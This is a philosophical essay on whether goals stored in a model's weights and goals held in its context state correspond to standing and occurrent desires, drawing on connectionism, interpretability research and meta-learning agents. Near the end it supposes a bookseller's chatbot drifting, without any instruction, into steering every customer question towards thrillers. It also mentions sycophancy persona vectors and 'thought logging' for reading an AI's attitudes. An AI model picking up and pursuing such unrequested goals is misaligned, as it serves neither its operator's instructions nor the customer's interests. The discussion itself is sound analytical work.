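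Many descriptions of people are ambiguous between the two. William Lyons, another philosopher of emotion, wrote that he was afraid of Alsatians even while sitting at his desk. Stout points out that this could mean he had a dormant fear or only that he would become frightened if an Alsatian appeared. "She likes soup" has the same ambiguity.

For beliefs, Stout credits the distinction to Robert Audi, who argued in 1994 that having a dispositional belief is different from being disposed to form a belief. Most people have never considered whether a piano is heavier than a teaspoon, but would immediately say yes if asked. Before being asked, they may only have been able to work out the answer, without already believing it. By contrast, a person who knows her telephone number believes it is hers even when she isn't thinking about it, because she has already learned it and needs only to recall it.

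The boundary isn't always sharp. If for twenty years a man has wanted soup every time he smelled it, people might reasonably disagree about whether he has a long-standing desire for soup or a very reliable tendency to form one. But a person can have one without the other, as the office workers do.

### Whether standing desires are really desires

Some philosophers hold that only occurrent desires are real, and that what we call a standing desire is just a disposition to generate occurrent ones. On this view, a person in dreamless sleep has no desires.

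The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that standing desires help to explain what people think and feel. For example, when Nora is in her boyfriend's kitchen, a new tin of tea catches her attention. A good explanation is that she already wanted to know what teas were available. She is delighted that the tea is a kind she hasn't tried, and a good explanation is that she already wanted to try new kinds.

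By the encyclopedia's definition, Nora's desire becomes occurrent as soon as it directs her attention to the tin. The argument must therefore concern the moment before, when the desire was inactive but would direct her attention if something relevant came into view. Opponents can agree that Nora's mind differed from that of someone with no interest in tea, but they will attribute the difference to whatever underlies her disposition to form desires about tea. The encyclopedia grants that this underlying state can serve as the explanation and claims only that calling it a standing desire is closer to how people ordinarily think about the mind.

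Put that way, the dispute can look like one about words, and a principle of Alston's strengthens that impression. He suggested that two descriptions refer to the same state of a thing if the states they describe would contribute in exactly the same way to everything the thing might do or undergo. A window is fragile because of its crystalline structure, and its fragility adds nothing to the effects of that structure, so the two are one state under two descriptions. If Nora's disposition and its basis in her brain are likewise one state, then something real exists between her episodes of wanting tea, and the only question is whether to call it a desire. Alston claimed only that his principle was a reasonable choice.

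But the example of the office workers gives a reason to call a standing desire a desire. Before lunch, both workers are disposed to generate an occurrent desire for soup, but only one of them already wants soup. Someone who thinks that standing desires are nothing more than such dispositions has to explain this difference. It could lie in some further feature of that worker's disposition. But a feature that accounts for her later disappointment and for any plans she made around lunch is more or less a standing desire.

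The strength of desires also counts against the sceptics. Burdman writes that seeing his daughter again is one of the things he wants most, though this desire stays in the background while he concentrates on his paper. If he came to believe that he might not see her again, he would be agitated and unable to think of anything else. He argues that his beliefs would have changed, not how much he wants to see her. If only occurrent desires were real, he would have no desire to see her while he was absorbed in writing, and one of his strongest desires would exist only intermittently, which is odd but not contradictory.

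The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that a person may be more ready to help a child when wide awake and cheerful than when sleepy or low, without wanting the child's welfare any more or less. A standing desire therefore can't simply be the person's current readiness to act.

### How long a desire lasts

The distinction between standing and occurrent desires concerns activity, though the terms suggest a difference in duration. Standing desires often last for years, and occurrent ones are often over in seconds. But on any account that treats occurrent states as active, including Bartlett's, a standing state can be brief and an occurrent one can last for hours.

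A chess player's desire to win may direct her attention throughout a four-hour game, in which case it is occurrent for four hours. A standing desire can be much shorter. Suppose an employee hears that there will be cake at three o'clock, decides that he would like a slice, and goes back to answering an email. Five minutes later he learns that the cake has gone, and he no longer wants any. For most of those five minutes, his desire for cake was a standing desire because it played no part in his thinking.

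Dispositions in general can be just as short-lived. In one of Stout's examples, closing a switch gives an electric circuit the disposition to carry a current, and opening the switch removes that disposition. A bad mood can make someone short-tempered for a single afternoon.

For Alston, whether something is an occurrence depends on its duration. He argued that a flash of light is an occurrence, even if it is steady while it lasts, because it is brief. A tennis player's attention to a single stroke is an occurrence for the same reason, even if attending is only a matter of being ready to respond in certain ways. By this standard, the desire for cake was an occurrence even while it was dormant. An occurrence in Alston's sense therefore need not be occurrent, and a writer who confuses the two terms can easily end up claiming that short-lived desires must be active.

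Burdman avoids the problem by distinguishing a standing desire's persistence, which is how long the person has it, from its rate of recurrence, which is how often the person occurrently wants the thing. He counts both as dimensions of the desire's strength, and neither determines the other. Someone might want to visit Japan for thirty years and think of it twice a year, while someone who has just quit smoking might want a cigarette every twenty minutes for a month and then never again.

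The intensity of an episode also depends on circumstances. Burdman cites a 1998 experiment in which smokers reported stronger cravings when experimenters had led them to expect a chance to smoke soon. He thinks the expectation changed how pressing the desire felt rather than how strong it was. Records of when a desire is active and how pressing it feels therefore reflect the person's situation and beliefs as well as the desire itself.

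## Whether trained goals are standing and prompted goals occurrent

Claim 3 holds only if the goals carried by parameters correspond to inactive desires and the goals carried by states correspond to active ones. It isn't enough for trained goals to outlast prompted ones.

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests a similar mapping. He wants researchers to be able to read an AI system's propositional attitudes, such as believing that it is hot outside or wanting it to be, from its internal workings. He suggests that a neural network's activations would encode occurrent attitudes and its weights would encode dispositional ones, which are roughly the same as standing attitudes. For example, he believes that Paris is the capital of France even while he is asleep, but he judges at a particular moment that France has won more medals than Australia.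 Although his examples are beliefs, he adds that a similar distinction applies to desires.

Chalmers offers this mapping as a rough guide to neural networks in general, and he isn't comparing training with prompting. Getting from his mapping to claim 3 requires the further premise that weights are parameters and activations are states. The mapping is also useful for the "thought logging" Chalmers hopes for, a system that would record an AI's most relevant attitudes over time, because its builders would need to know where to look for those attitudes.

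### Beliefs spread across shared weights

The mapping comes from an older debate about connectionism, an approach to cognitive science that models thinking with networks of simple units and weighted connections. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued that if a certain family of connectionist models correctly describes human memory, then beliefs do not exist. They took no position on whether the models were right. Their examples are mostly beliefs, but they thought the argument also applied to desires and the other attitudes.

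The argument starts from two common-sense assumptions about attitudes. The first is that people can gain or lose them one at a time. Henry might wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. The second is that one attitude can cause an action while another that could have caused it does not. Alice might go to the office today only because she wants to talk to her research assistant, even if her desire to send some emails would have been enough on its own.

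Ramsey and colleagues then built a network for which these assumptions seem to fail. Network A had sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They trained it to judge whether sixteen propositions, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have legs", were true, and stopped when its output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. It could generalise a little, accepting "Cats have legs" and rejecting "Cats have scales", neither of which had been in its training. But no part of the network stored any one proposition. They trained Network B in the same way with one added proposition, "Fish have eggs", and its weights differed from Network A's in many places. They could not identify any of these differences as the belief about fish eggs. They concluded that it made no sense to ask whether one stored belief had caused a particular answer.

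Critics answered with a mapping very like Chalmers's. Some proposed that the belief that dogs have fur is the pattern of activation on the four hidden units when the network receives that proposition (21, 75, 73, 12 in Network A). Ramsey and colleagues replied that people keep thousands of beliefs for years without using them, whereas a network has at most one pattern at a time and loses it when the input changes. Other critics identified long-standing beliefs with dispositions to produce such patterns, and occurrent beliefs with the patterns themselves. Ramsey and colleagues accepted that the dispositions last, but objected that the same weights underlie all of them, so there is no obvious way for one to be active while the others are inactive.

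The same difficulty affects trained goals. Suppose training has made a chatbot concise and unwilling to help people find pirated books. A customer asks which roses grow in shade, and the chatbot gives a short answer. Both tendencies come from the same weights, and the chatbot used those weights to produce the answer, so we can't conclude from its use of the weights that only the goal of being concise was active.

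Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, found a gap in Ramsey and colleagues' argument. They hadn't tried to show that distributed representations cause nothing, so a belief could still be spread across a network and have effects. Egan also denied that a cause at one level of description must correspond to a single unit at the level below. A molecular geneticist can say that a gene causes sickle cell anaemia even if the chemical structure that makes up the gene has no special significance for biochemistry. She suggested that a network's learning history and connection strengths may explain its standing beliefs, and its current activations may explain its occurrent ones. She saw no reason to insist on the same kind of explanation for both.

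Botterill and Carruthers (1999), in *The Philosophy of Psychology*, conceded less. They allowed that some memories, especially the ability to recognise things, might share storage as Network A's propositions do, but they held that reasoning requires separate active states. Someone who wants to eat an apple and sees one in the fruit bowl forms the intention to eat that apple. For this to be rational and not a coincidence, the desire, the belief and the intention must share content. Botterill and Carruthers doubted that a distributed network could reliably preserve this shared content. If one could, they asked why it should not be described as a system of symbols running on a network.

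These replies leave more room for trained goals to be standing goals than Ramsey and colleagues' conclusion does. Several standing goals can share all of a model's weights if something distinguishes them when they become active. If activations distinguish them, Chalmers's mapping is at least half right.

### The argument for claim 3

Nobody seems to have set out the argument from the mapping to claim 3 in full. It would go something like this:

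1. While a goal is inactive, a network can retain it only in its weights.
2. A goal becomes active only by affecting the network's activations.
3. Weights are parameters, and activations are states.
4. So the goals that parameters carry correspond to standing desires, and the goals that states carry correspond to occurrent desires.

The claim about inactive goals is the easiest to refute, because a prompted goal can persist while the model isn't using it. Suppose the bookseller's system prompt also tells the chatbot to offer store credit to anyone who asks for a refund. A customer discusses detective novels for fifty turns. She then says that a book arrived damaged and asks for her money back, and the chatbot offers her store credit. The chatbot had this goal for fifty turns without using it. The goal was stored in the state, in the rows of the key–value cache that came from the instruction,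 and not in the weights, which are the same in conversations without the instruction.

In the thin sense of "goal", a goal has to help predict what the system will choose. The refund instruction does this at turn thirty, before the customer has asked for her money back, just as many standing desires in people help predict choices that haven't come up yet. One could object that the instruction is like a note in an employee's pocket, and that the employee acquires the goal only on reading it. But if the same model runs in two conversations, one with the instruction and one without, the weights make both copies ready to adopt the refund policy if someone states it, and only the copy with the instruction will apply the policy without hearing it again. That copy is like the office worker who already wants soup, while the other is like the worker who would want some if he smelled it.

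The two conversations also show a weakness in the idea that weights encode an AI's dispositional attitudes. A capable chatbot's weights make it ready to pursue almost any goal a prompt might state. If every such readiness counted as a standing goal, the chatbot would have standing goals to sell sponsored titles, to sell only unsponsored ones and to sell nothing. A standing goal therefore requires more than weights that enable the model to adopt that goal.

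Being part of a transformer's state and being active now are different properties, though they overlap. Most of the vectors in the model's cache may have little effect on the current token, and the activations that the model discards after each token never enter the state.

Network A had no cache, which may explain why the mapping once looked complete. It could store a belief only in its weights, which lasted, or its activations, which didn't. Ramsey and colleagues denied that activation patterns could be long-standing beliefs because a network has only one pattern at a time and loses it with the next input. Neither reason applies to a cache, which can hold thousands of rows at once and keep each until the conversation ends.

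Prompted goals resemble common-sense desires more closely than trained goals do in that they are easier to remove individually. If the bookseller deletes the refund instruction from the transcript and rebuilds the cache, the chatbot should lose that goal and keep the others, much as Henry forgot only where his keys were. If two instructions could each explain a recommendation, as in Alice's case, one can rerun the conversation without one or the other to see what changes. Removing a single trained goal is much harder because the weights that produce it also serve other functions.

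The table below gives an example of each combination.

| | Standing (inactive now) | Occurrent (active now) |
|---|---|---|
| **Parameters carry the goal** | A trained unwillingness to help with piracy, while a customer asks about roses | Trained brevity, while the model shortens a reply |
| **The state carries the goal** | The instruction to offer store credit, while a customer discusses detective novels | The instruction to promote sponsored titles, while the chatbot recommends one |

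Claim 3 predicts only the top-left and bottom-right cells, but the other two also describe ordinary cases. A model trained to be concise pursues brevity in almost every reply, and many system prompts contain instructions for situations that never arise in a given conversation.

### What counts as active in a network

The table uses the restricted sense of "active", in which a desire is active only while it is playing one of its characteristic roles. Someone might try to defend claim 3 by using another account of "occurrent", so the other accounts' implications for a network are also worth checking.

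Some arithmetic shows how a cached instruction can be at rest and then come into use. For each new token, self-attention divides its attention among the rows of the cache. A row's share is proportional to e raised to the power of its score, which measures how well its key matches the current query. Suppose the cache has 1,000 rows and, to keep things simple, a single row represents the refund instruction. While the customer discusses novels, that row scores 8 points lower than each of the others. Its share is

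e⁻⁸ / (999 + e⁻⁸) ≈ 0.0000003

When she asks for her money back, it scores 8 points higher than the others, and its share becomes

e⁸ / (999 + e⁸) ≈ 0.75

The figures in this example are invented, and a real instruction would occupy many rows in many layers. But in real models too, standard self-attention never gives a row a share of exactly zero, and the row stays the same whether or not the model is using it.

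The second feature is awkward for Bartlett's view that occurrent states are active in the sense of changing. If the change has to be in whatever stores the goal, neither trained nor prompted goals are ever occurrent, because the weights and the cached rows don't change. If it has to be in the current activations instead, both kinds of goal can be occurrent.

An account that counts any causal interaction as activity would awkwardly make all of a model's goals occurrent all the time, including its unwillingness to help with piracy while it recommends roses. A dense network uses every weight in its layers for every token, and every cached row gets a nonzero share of attention. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their weights for each token, but different goals can still share the weights in use.

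Here is how the accounts apply to the two cases that cause trouble for claim 3:

| What makes a goal occurrent | Trained brevity, while the model shortens a reply | Refund instruction, before anyone asks for a refund |
|---|---|---|
| It is conscious | Unknown | Unknown |
| It is the manifestation of a disposition | Occurrent | Standing |
| Whatever stores it is changing | Standing | Standing |
| It has any causal influence | Occurrent | Occurrent, but barely |
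| It plays a desire's characteristic role | Occurrent | Standing |

To save claim 3, an account would have to classify brevity as standing and the refund instruction as occurrent. None of the accounts clearly does. One based on consciousness might, if an LLM were conscious of its unused instructions but not of its trained tendencies. There is no obvious reason to expect that.

Two contributions to a 1999 debate about consciousness support treating these questions separately. Schröder (1999) argued in *What has consciousness to do with explicit representations and stable activation vectors?* that whether a representation is explicit depends on how the system processes it as well as on its structure. The cached row illustrates this, since it has the same structure at turns thirty and fifty-one. Velmans (1999) argued in *Neural activation, information, and phenomenal consciousness* that representations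 can be well formed and causally active without being conscious. If so, finding an active goal in a network would not show that the network was conscious of it.

### Why an active trained goal leaves traces in the state

The remaining premise, that goals become active by affecting activations, is plausible, because weights influence a reply only through the activations computed with them. But the premise doesn't support the conclusion, since a goal can be active in one place and stored in another. When the concise model cuts a reply short, its brevity leaves traces in the cache, but the goal is still stored in the parameters.

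Within an episode, trained goals affect the state, but prompted goals don't affect the parameters. An inactive prompted goal stays in the state until the chatbot uses it or the conversation ends.

How much of claim 3 is true depends partly on whether a standing desire and its active form are one desire or two. If Goldman is right that they are two, a concise model has a standing goal in its weights and a separate occurrent goal in its activations whenever it writes a reply. Each occurrent goal would then belong to a particular episode, which is part of what claim 3 requires. If Stout is right that they are one, there is no second goal to assign to the state. Even on Goldman's view, the refund instruction remains a problem for claim 3, because it is inactive and belongs to a single episode.

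### Evidence from inside networks

Ramsey and colleagues admitted that their argument would be in serious trouble if someone discovered that networks encode propositions separately in some hidden way, but they thought their critics had to show that this was likely. Researchers have since found patterns of activation that work somewhat like separate goals, although each finding can be interpreted in other ways.

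In an early example, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined a network trained by reinforcement learning to find cheese in a maze. Eleven of the network's channels, or grids of activations, tracked where the cheese was. Editing these activations partly redirected the network to other squares, without retraining it or moving the cheese. The tendency to head for a target came from the weights and the target's location from the activations, much as k stays the same in the heater while g changes.

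It is less clear that the edit changed a goal. It may have changed something more like a belief about where the cheese was, in which case the network wanted cheese all along and went to the wrong place. Chalmers warns that finding the concepts *kill* and *humans* active in a system doesn't reveal whether it represents "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans", and that finding a whole proposition doesn't reveal whether the system believes it or wants it. The maze experiment shows that activations can control where a trained network goes, but not whether they encode a belief or a goal.

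Two other papers from 2023, *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, by Hendel, Geva and Globerson, and *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, by Todd and colleagues, examined tasks that come from the context. In both, the experimenters gave language models a few examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital, and extracted from the activations a vector that represented the task. When they inserted the vector while the model processed a prompt without examples, the model tended to perform the task anyway, so the vector helped cause the behaviour. Todd and colleagues also found that their vectors worked in contexts very different from the original ones. This partly answers Botterill and Carruthers, who expected activation patterns in distributed networks to be unstable when the inputs changed.

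These experiments support the claim that a prompted task can be occurrent in a network's activations, but not that prompted goals are always occurrent, because the experiments involved tasks that the model was about to perform. Testing the refund case would require looking for the instruction's vector during the fifty turns about novels, then checking whether it grew stronger when the customer asked for her money back.

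Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) compared training and prompting more directly in *Persona Vectors*. They found directions in the activations of language models that corresponded to character traits such as sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. System prompts that encouraged a trait shifted the activations along its direction, and so did fine-tuning that changed how strongly a model showed the trait. A trait isn't quite a goal, but if goals behave the same way, trained and prompted goals look alike while they are active and differ in whether they persist after a reset.

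### Standing across episodes and standing within one

A defender of claim 3 could drop the word "occurrent" and claim instead that goals carried by parameters are standing across episodes, while goals carried by states are standing only within one. Brevity is standing across episodes because the model has it in every conversation, even when it has no bearing on what the model is doing. The refund instruction is standing within an episode because the chatbot keeps it through fifty turns without using it and loses it at the reset. Either goal can become active without changing its category, so the revised claim allows all four cells of the table.

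The revised claim holds, but mostly because it repeats the definitions, under which goals carried by parameters persist across episodes. It adds only that a goal can belong to a single episode and still go unused for part of it. It also gives up the original comparison between standing and occurrent goals, because both sides now concern standing goals.

The boundary between a chatbot's episodes is sharp because software imposes it, and it has no close counterpart in people. Human desires differ in what Burdman calls persistence, but only by degree. Nothing in ordinary life returns a person's mind to a fixed starting point, and someone who wants cake before a nap may well want it afterwards.

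It is better to treat the two distinctions as answers to separate questions. A goal's survival after a reset depends on whether it is held in parameters or in a state, while its being standing or occurrent depends on whether it is currently active. Anyone building Chalmers's thought log will need both answers. A log of active goals would have missed the refund instruction for the fifty turns it was inactive, and a search of the weights would never have found it because it was held in a state.

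## Recurrent networks that learn while their weights stay fixed

The prompted goals discussed so far are written instructions, such as telling the chatbot to sell sponsored titles or offer store credit. A recurrent network can also acquire a preference that nobody has stated, from rewards alone, while its weights stay fixed. This conflicts with the assumption that parameters hold what a system has learned and states hold only what it has been told.

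### A preference for the left arm

A two-armed bandit is a pair of slot machines, or arms, that pay out with unknown probabilities. The player has to find out which arm pays better while playing. Consider an agent whose state is a single number, h. It goes left when h is above 0, goes right when h is below 0, and picks at random when h is exactly 0. After each choice it updates h by the rule

h ← 0.8h + 0.2s

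where s is +1 after a rewarded left choice, −1 after a rewarded right choice, and 0 after a choice that pays nothing. Every episode starts with h at 0.

Suppose the agent happens to go left first in one episode and is rewarded for going left three times in a row, and in another episode the same happens with going right.

| Rewards so far | h when left pays | h when right pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
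| 1 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| 2 | 0.36 | −0.36 |
| 3 | 0.488 | −0.488 |

The agent now goes left in one episode and right in the other. The parameters (0.8, 0.2, the threshold and the starting value) are the same in both, so the difference must come from h. Swapping the two values of h would swap the preferences.

The preference can also outlast the rewards that produced it. If going left is no longer rewarded, h shrinks by a fifth with each choice, from 0.488 to 0.390 to 0.312, but it never reaches 0, so the agent keeps going left for the rest of the episode. A better rule would also set s to −1 after an unrewarded left choice and to +1 after an unrewarded right one. Then h would go from 0.488 to 0.190 to −0.048, and the agent would switch after two failures. The parameters thus determine how much the events recorded in the state affect the agent's choices.

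### Training a network to learn

A person chose the update rule in this example, but training can also produce one. In *Learning To Learn Using Gradient Descent*, Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell (2001) trained recurrent networks on sequences of examples, using a different mathematical function to generate each sequence. At each step, a network received a new input and the correct answer for the previous one, then predicted the answer for the new input. No fixed set of answers could do well across all the sequences, so gradient descent favoured weights that made the network adapt quickly to each sequence's function. The experimenters reset the network's state after each sequence.

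The most demanding test used quadratic functions of two variables, each with six randomly drawn coefficients. The network that succeeded was a long short-term memory (LSTM), a recurrent network in which gates control what enters and leaves its memory cells. It had 5,373 weights, and after training it could approximate any function in the set from about 35 examples. On an easier task with Boolean functions such as AND and OR, the LSTM succeeded where three other combinations of network and training method failed. So to learn this way, a recurrent network also needs a state that can hold information for long enough and a training method that can find suitable weights.

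*Meta-Learning with Backpropagation* (Younger, Hochreiter and Conwell, 2001), a companion paper, examined what the memory cells contained. The network that learned the sixteen Boolean functions of two arguments stored a four-digit binary code identifying the current function. Another network, trained on functions with three adjustable coefficients, stored three continuous values. In both cases the state held something like a description of the current function, and the weights held the procedure for working it out.

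Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, used rewards instead of the correct answers that these networks received. They trained an LSTM with 48 hidden units on 20,000 two-armed bandits, each with newly drawn payout probabilities and lasting 100 choices. At every step the network received its last action, the resulting reward and the step number. They then set the learning rate to zero, so that no weight could change, and tested the network on 300 new bandits, resetting its state before each.

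With its weights frozen, the network still found the better arm. It lost less reward than Thompson sampling and UCB, two standard methods designed by people, but more than the Gittins index, which served as the optimum. These results average the best five of 100 training configurations. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward from the network's inputs, its performance fell to chance. The weights alone therefore did not favour the better arm, and the network had to learn from the rewards which arm was better.

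Another of their tasks separates what the weights held from what the state held. In each episode, the network made five choices among eleven arms. One of the first ten arms paid 5 and the other nine paid 1. The eleventh arm never paid more than 1, but its payout revealed the location of the best arm. A reward of 0.2, for example, meant that the second arm paid 5. The best arm changed from episode to episode, while the eleventh arm was always the informative one. The trained network pulled the eleventh arm once and then immediately switched to the arm that paid 5. Its weights held the role of the eleventh arm, which it had learned over many episodes, while its state held the location of the best arm, which it had to find again in each episode.

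In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained similar agents to find a target in small mazes. An agent had two attempts at each maze. It kept its state between attempts but not between mazes, so both attempts count as one episode in the sense used here. In the best training run, successful searches of new mazes took an average of 52.4 steps on the first attempt and 39.1 on the second. The second route was no longer than the first in 91.7% of mazes. Occasionally an agent seemed to forget where the target was and searched for it again.

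The same paper also reports tests on bandit problems. With 10 arms and 100 choices, the trained network earned an average of 83.5 rewards, slightly more than the 82.8 from an approximation of the Gittins index. With 50 arms and 500 choices, the network earned 438.9 and the approximation earned 463.7. Duan and colleagues then trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins choices, and it performed as well as the approximation. This kind of network could therefore carry out a better learning procedure with fixed weights than the one reinforcement learning had found.

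*Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes the training of the weights in RL² as slow learning and the changes in the hidden state as fast adaptation. It adds that the two stages are separable in theory, even though a single network does both. The survey describes the 2016 design more clearly but offers no new evidence about it.

Brains may have something like the division between parameters and states. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) reports a study of reversal learning, in which the choice that brings a reward changes from time to time. Improvement between sessions relied on changes to synapses in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, while learning within a session relied on recurrent activity in the same region. However, a brain has no clean reset between sessions.

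### Evolved circuits that learn which food to eat

An older line of research used artificial evolution to produce networks that learn with fixed weights. Experimenters start with random networks, copy the best performers with small changes, and repeat. In 1994, Yamauchi and Beer evolved continuous-time recurrent networks, whose neurons change smoothly rather than in steps, to generate and learn short sequences of bits. Jesper Blynel, who extended the approach to simulated robots in mazes, writes that the learning came "simply from internal dynamics of the evolved networks".

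*The Dynamics of Associative Learning in Evolved Model Circuits* (Phattanasri, Chiel and Beer, 2007) explains in detail how such a network works. The task is modeled on experiments with the sea slug *Aplysia*. A simulated animal smells one of two foods, opens or closes its mouth, and later receives a signal that indicates whether that was right. In one environment only the first food is edible, and in the other only the second is. The environment can change without warning.

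The best circuit had three neurons and 21 evolved parameters. It scored 99.97% of the maximum over 500 sets of all possible ten-meal sequences, with one change of environment in each. The score ignored the first, unavoidable mistakes. After a change, the circuit made one wrong choice, received negative feedback, and then responded correctly to both foods, including the one it had not yet encountered in the new environment.

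The circuit's memory depends on two resting points. When there is no smell and no feedback, its activity drifts towards one or the other, depending on where it starts. The set of starting positions that lead to a given resting point is that point's basin of attraction. The circuit stores which environment it is in by keeping its activity in one of the basins. Negative feedback pushes the activity into the other basin, so the next smell produces a different response.

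The memory can be a value from a continuous range rather than a choice between two alternatives. In *Associative learning on a continuum in evolved dynamical networks*, Izquierdo, Harvey and Beer (2008) evolved networks with fixed synaptic weights to associate food with a temperature, and extended the task from a fixed set of temperatures to a continuous range. In an earlier paper, *The Dynamics of Associative Learning in an Evolved Situated Agent*, Izquierdo and Harvey (2007) required the agent to move around in search of food and to relearn the association during its lifetime.

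Phattanasri and colleagues call learning "a behavioral phenomenon" whose mechanism has to be found by experiment. Gregor observes that people often use the word for changes in weights, and by that usage an agent like Wang and colleagues' adapts without learning. The behavioral usage seems better here, because whether the agent has a preference for the left arm doesn't depend on what we call the process that produced it.

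### The argument from sameness of function

These results suggest an objection to the whole proposal. States can improve with experience, and they can also store what a system has learned and direct what it does, the two functions that made weights seem special. If parameters have no function that states lack, the distinction between them may not matter.

Younger and colleagues describe a conversion that makes the objection more precise. Take a connection with weight w, which multiplies its input x to give the output wx. Suppose a learning rule adds 0.1 × error × x to w after each example. The conversion turns w into a signal, m, that circulates in a loop of neurons. Another unit multiplies m by x, and fixed connections apply the learning rule to m. If w and m both start at 0.5, then after an example with x = 2 and an error of 1, both are 0.7. For the next input of 2, both versions produce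 1.4. The first network has changed a weight and the second has changed only its activity, but their outputs are the same. (Younger and colleagues leave some details of timing out of their description, and so does this example.)

The bandit agent is a simpler example of this. Imagine a second agent with the same update rule but a starting value of 0.2 instead of 0. Before its first choice, it already has the value that the first agent reaches after one rewarded left choice. If both then receive the same rewards, they will behave alike for the rest of the episode, even though the second agent's preference comes from a parameter and the first agent's from a state.

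Claim 1 distinguishes parameters from states by whether they are shared, not by what they do, so it can still hold when both do the same job. The heater's factory default and a user's request also do the same job, but only the default is a parameter.

Like rewriting the heater's equation, the conversion preserves the distinction between parameters and states. If the first network keeps its weight w at 0.7 when a new episode begins, while the signal m in the second returns to 0.5, an input of 2 produces outputs of 1.4 and 1.0, so the networks are no longer equivalent. They stay equivalent across episodes only if m returns to its starting value whenever w does and carries over whenever w does.

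However much a system stores in its state, its parameters still determine how it begins each episode and how it responds to what happens next. When an episode begins, the state is at its starting value, which is a parameter, so only parameters and the first input can affect what the system does. An engineer could move the learning rule into the state too, but another rule would have to update it, and something would have to set its starting value.

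It would be tempting to add that weights and states are not interchangeable in practice. Miconi, Clune and Stanley (2018), in *Differentiable plasticity*, seem to offer good evidence for this. They gave each connection in a network an effective strength of

w + α × Hebb

where Hebb is a running average of how strongly the activity of the two connected neurons has gone together, and α determines how much that average counts. In a test of memorising patterns, a network of 51 neurons with these changeable connections reached an error below 1% within 2,000 episodes. An LSTM with 2,050 neurons took about 500,000 episodes to solve the task, and did so imperfectly.

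But this comparison is between two kinds of state. Miconi and colleagues set every Hebb value to zero at the start of each episode, while w and α carry over between episodes. In its simplest form, their rule for updating Hebb is the same running average as the bandit agent's rule for h, with the product of two neurons' activities in place of s. Storing memory in the connections worked far better than storing it in the neurons' activity, but the reset erases both, so the result shows only that where memory is stored affects performance.

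Letting connections change during a task does not always help. Phattanasri and colleagues also evolved circuits with changeable connection strengths. Every attempt with four or five neurons failed, and only two of 15 attempts with six neurons succeeded. In the best of those circuits, the connections changed as fast as the neurons' activity and behaved more like extra neurons than like a slow record of experience. By contrast, *Levels of Dynamics and Adaptive Behavior in Evolutionary Neural Controllers* reports that networks with fixed and changeable connections performed similarly on two tasks, but that changeable ones coped better when the relation between sensing and movement changed afterwards. Which kind of storage works better seems to depend on the task and on how the network was found, and we can't infer from it what will survive a reset.

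### What a reset removes and what it leaves

If the reply is right, a reset should erase what these systems have learned about whatever varied between episodes during training and keep what they have learned about whatever stayed the same. In most of these experiments the researchers reset the state before each new test, so their designs show what is lost and what remains.

| System | What a reset removes | What a reset leaves |
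|---|---|---|
| Bandit agent with h | The preference for one arm | The rule for updating h |
| Wang and colleagues' agent with eleven arms | Which arm pays 5 | The policy of trying the eleventh arm first |
| Duan and colleagues' maze agent | Where the target is | The ability to search a new maze |
| Phattanasri and colleagues' circuit | Which food is edible | The tendency to change its response to both foods after one mistake |
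| Miconi and colleagues' network | The patterns it has memorised | The ability to memorise new ones |

Weights can hold assumptions about the world as well as abilities. Wang and colleagues trained some agents on bandits whose two payout probabilities always added up to 1, so a bad result from one arm was evidence in favor of the other. These agents did better on new bandits of that kind than agents trained on unrelated arms, but worse when the arms were unrelated. The assumption that the arms were linked was stored in their weights, so it was present after every reset, whether or not it was true of the next bandit.

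Learning occurs in both parameters and states, so the division between them doesn't separate learning from using what was learned. Resetting the state removes both facts, such as where the target is, and preferences, such as the bandit agent's preference for left. The parameters, which the reset leaves unchanged, hold both assumptions and ways of acting, so the division doesn't separate knowledge from goals either.

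### Which claims suffer

These experiments do not weaken Claim 1. The sharing test correctly classifies every quantity in them, including the Hebb values, which a storage test would misclassify.

Claim 2 is harder to defend, because the bandit agent's preference for left seems to be neither a trained goal nor a prompted one. The agent received no text instruction to prefer left, and its weights didn't change when it acquired the preference. An agent like Wang and colleagues' prefers left only because training gave it weights that respond to rewards, which is a reason to call the preference a trained goal. But the same weights produce a preference for right in another episode, so training explains why the agent comes to prefer some arm, not why it prefers left. If the preference did count as a trained goal, claim 2 would be false, because the preference is stored in the agent's state.

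A better defence is that the agent wants reward, a goal that its parameters carry, and that the preference in its state is only a record of where the reward is, not a goal. This is probably the right description of the published systems, because they give up an option once it stops bringing reward, so they were presumably treating it as a means. Phattanasri and colleagues' circuit stops eating a food when the feedback turns negative. In another of Wang and colleagues' experiments, the better arm could change during an episode, and the network followed it, adjusting faster in episodes with frequent changes.

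The defence doesn't work for the first version of the bandit agent, which keeps choosing left after left has stopped producing rewards. From then on, "it is trying to go left" predicts its choices better than "it is trying to get rewards". In the thin sense of "goal", the agent has acquired a goal during the episode, and its state carries that goal. The agent is a toy, and training for reward would tend to eliminate its rule. Still, it shows that recurrent states aren't limited to recording facts.

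Something similar could happen in a language model, where the key–value cache is the state. Suppose a customer is friendly whenever the bookseller's chatbot mentions thrillers and curt about everything else, and by the twentieth turn the chatbot is steering every question towards thrillers. The system prompt would contain no instruction to do this, and the transcript would contain the customer's reactions but no request to sell thrillers. A copy of the model in another conversation would not have this tendency.

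So claim 2 is right about the goals it names, but it leaves out goals that a system picks up within an episode without anyone asking for them. The amended claim would be that parameters carry trained goals, and states carry both prompted goals and goals learned during the episode.

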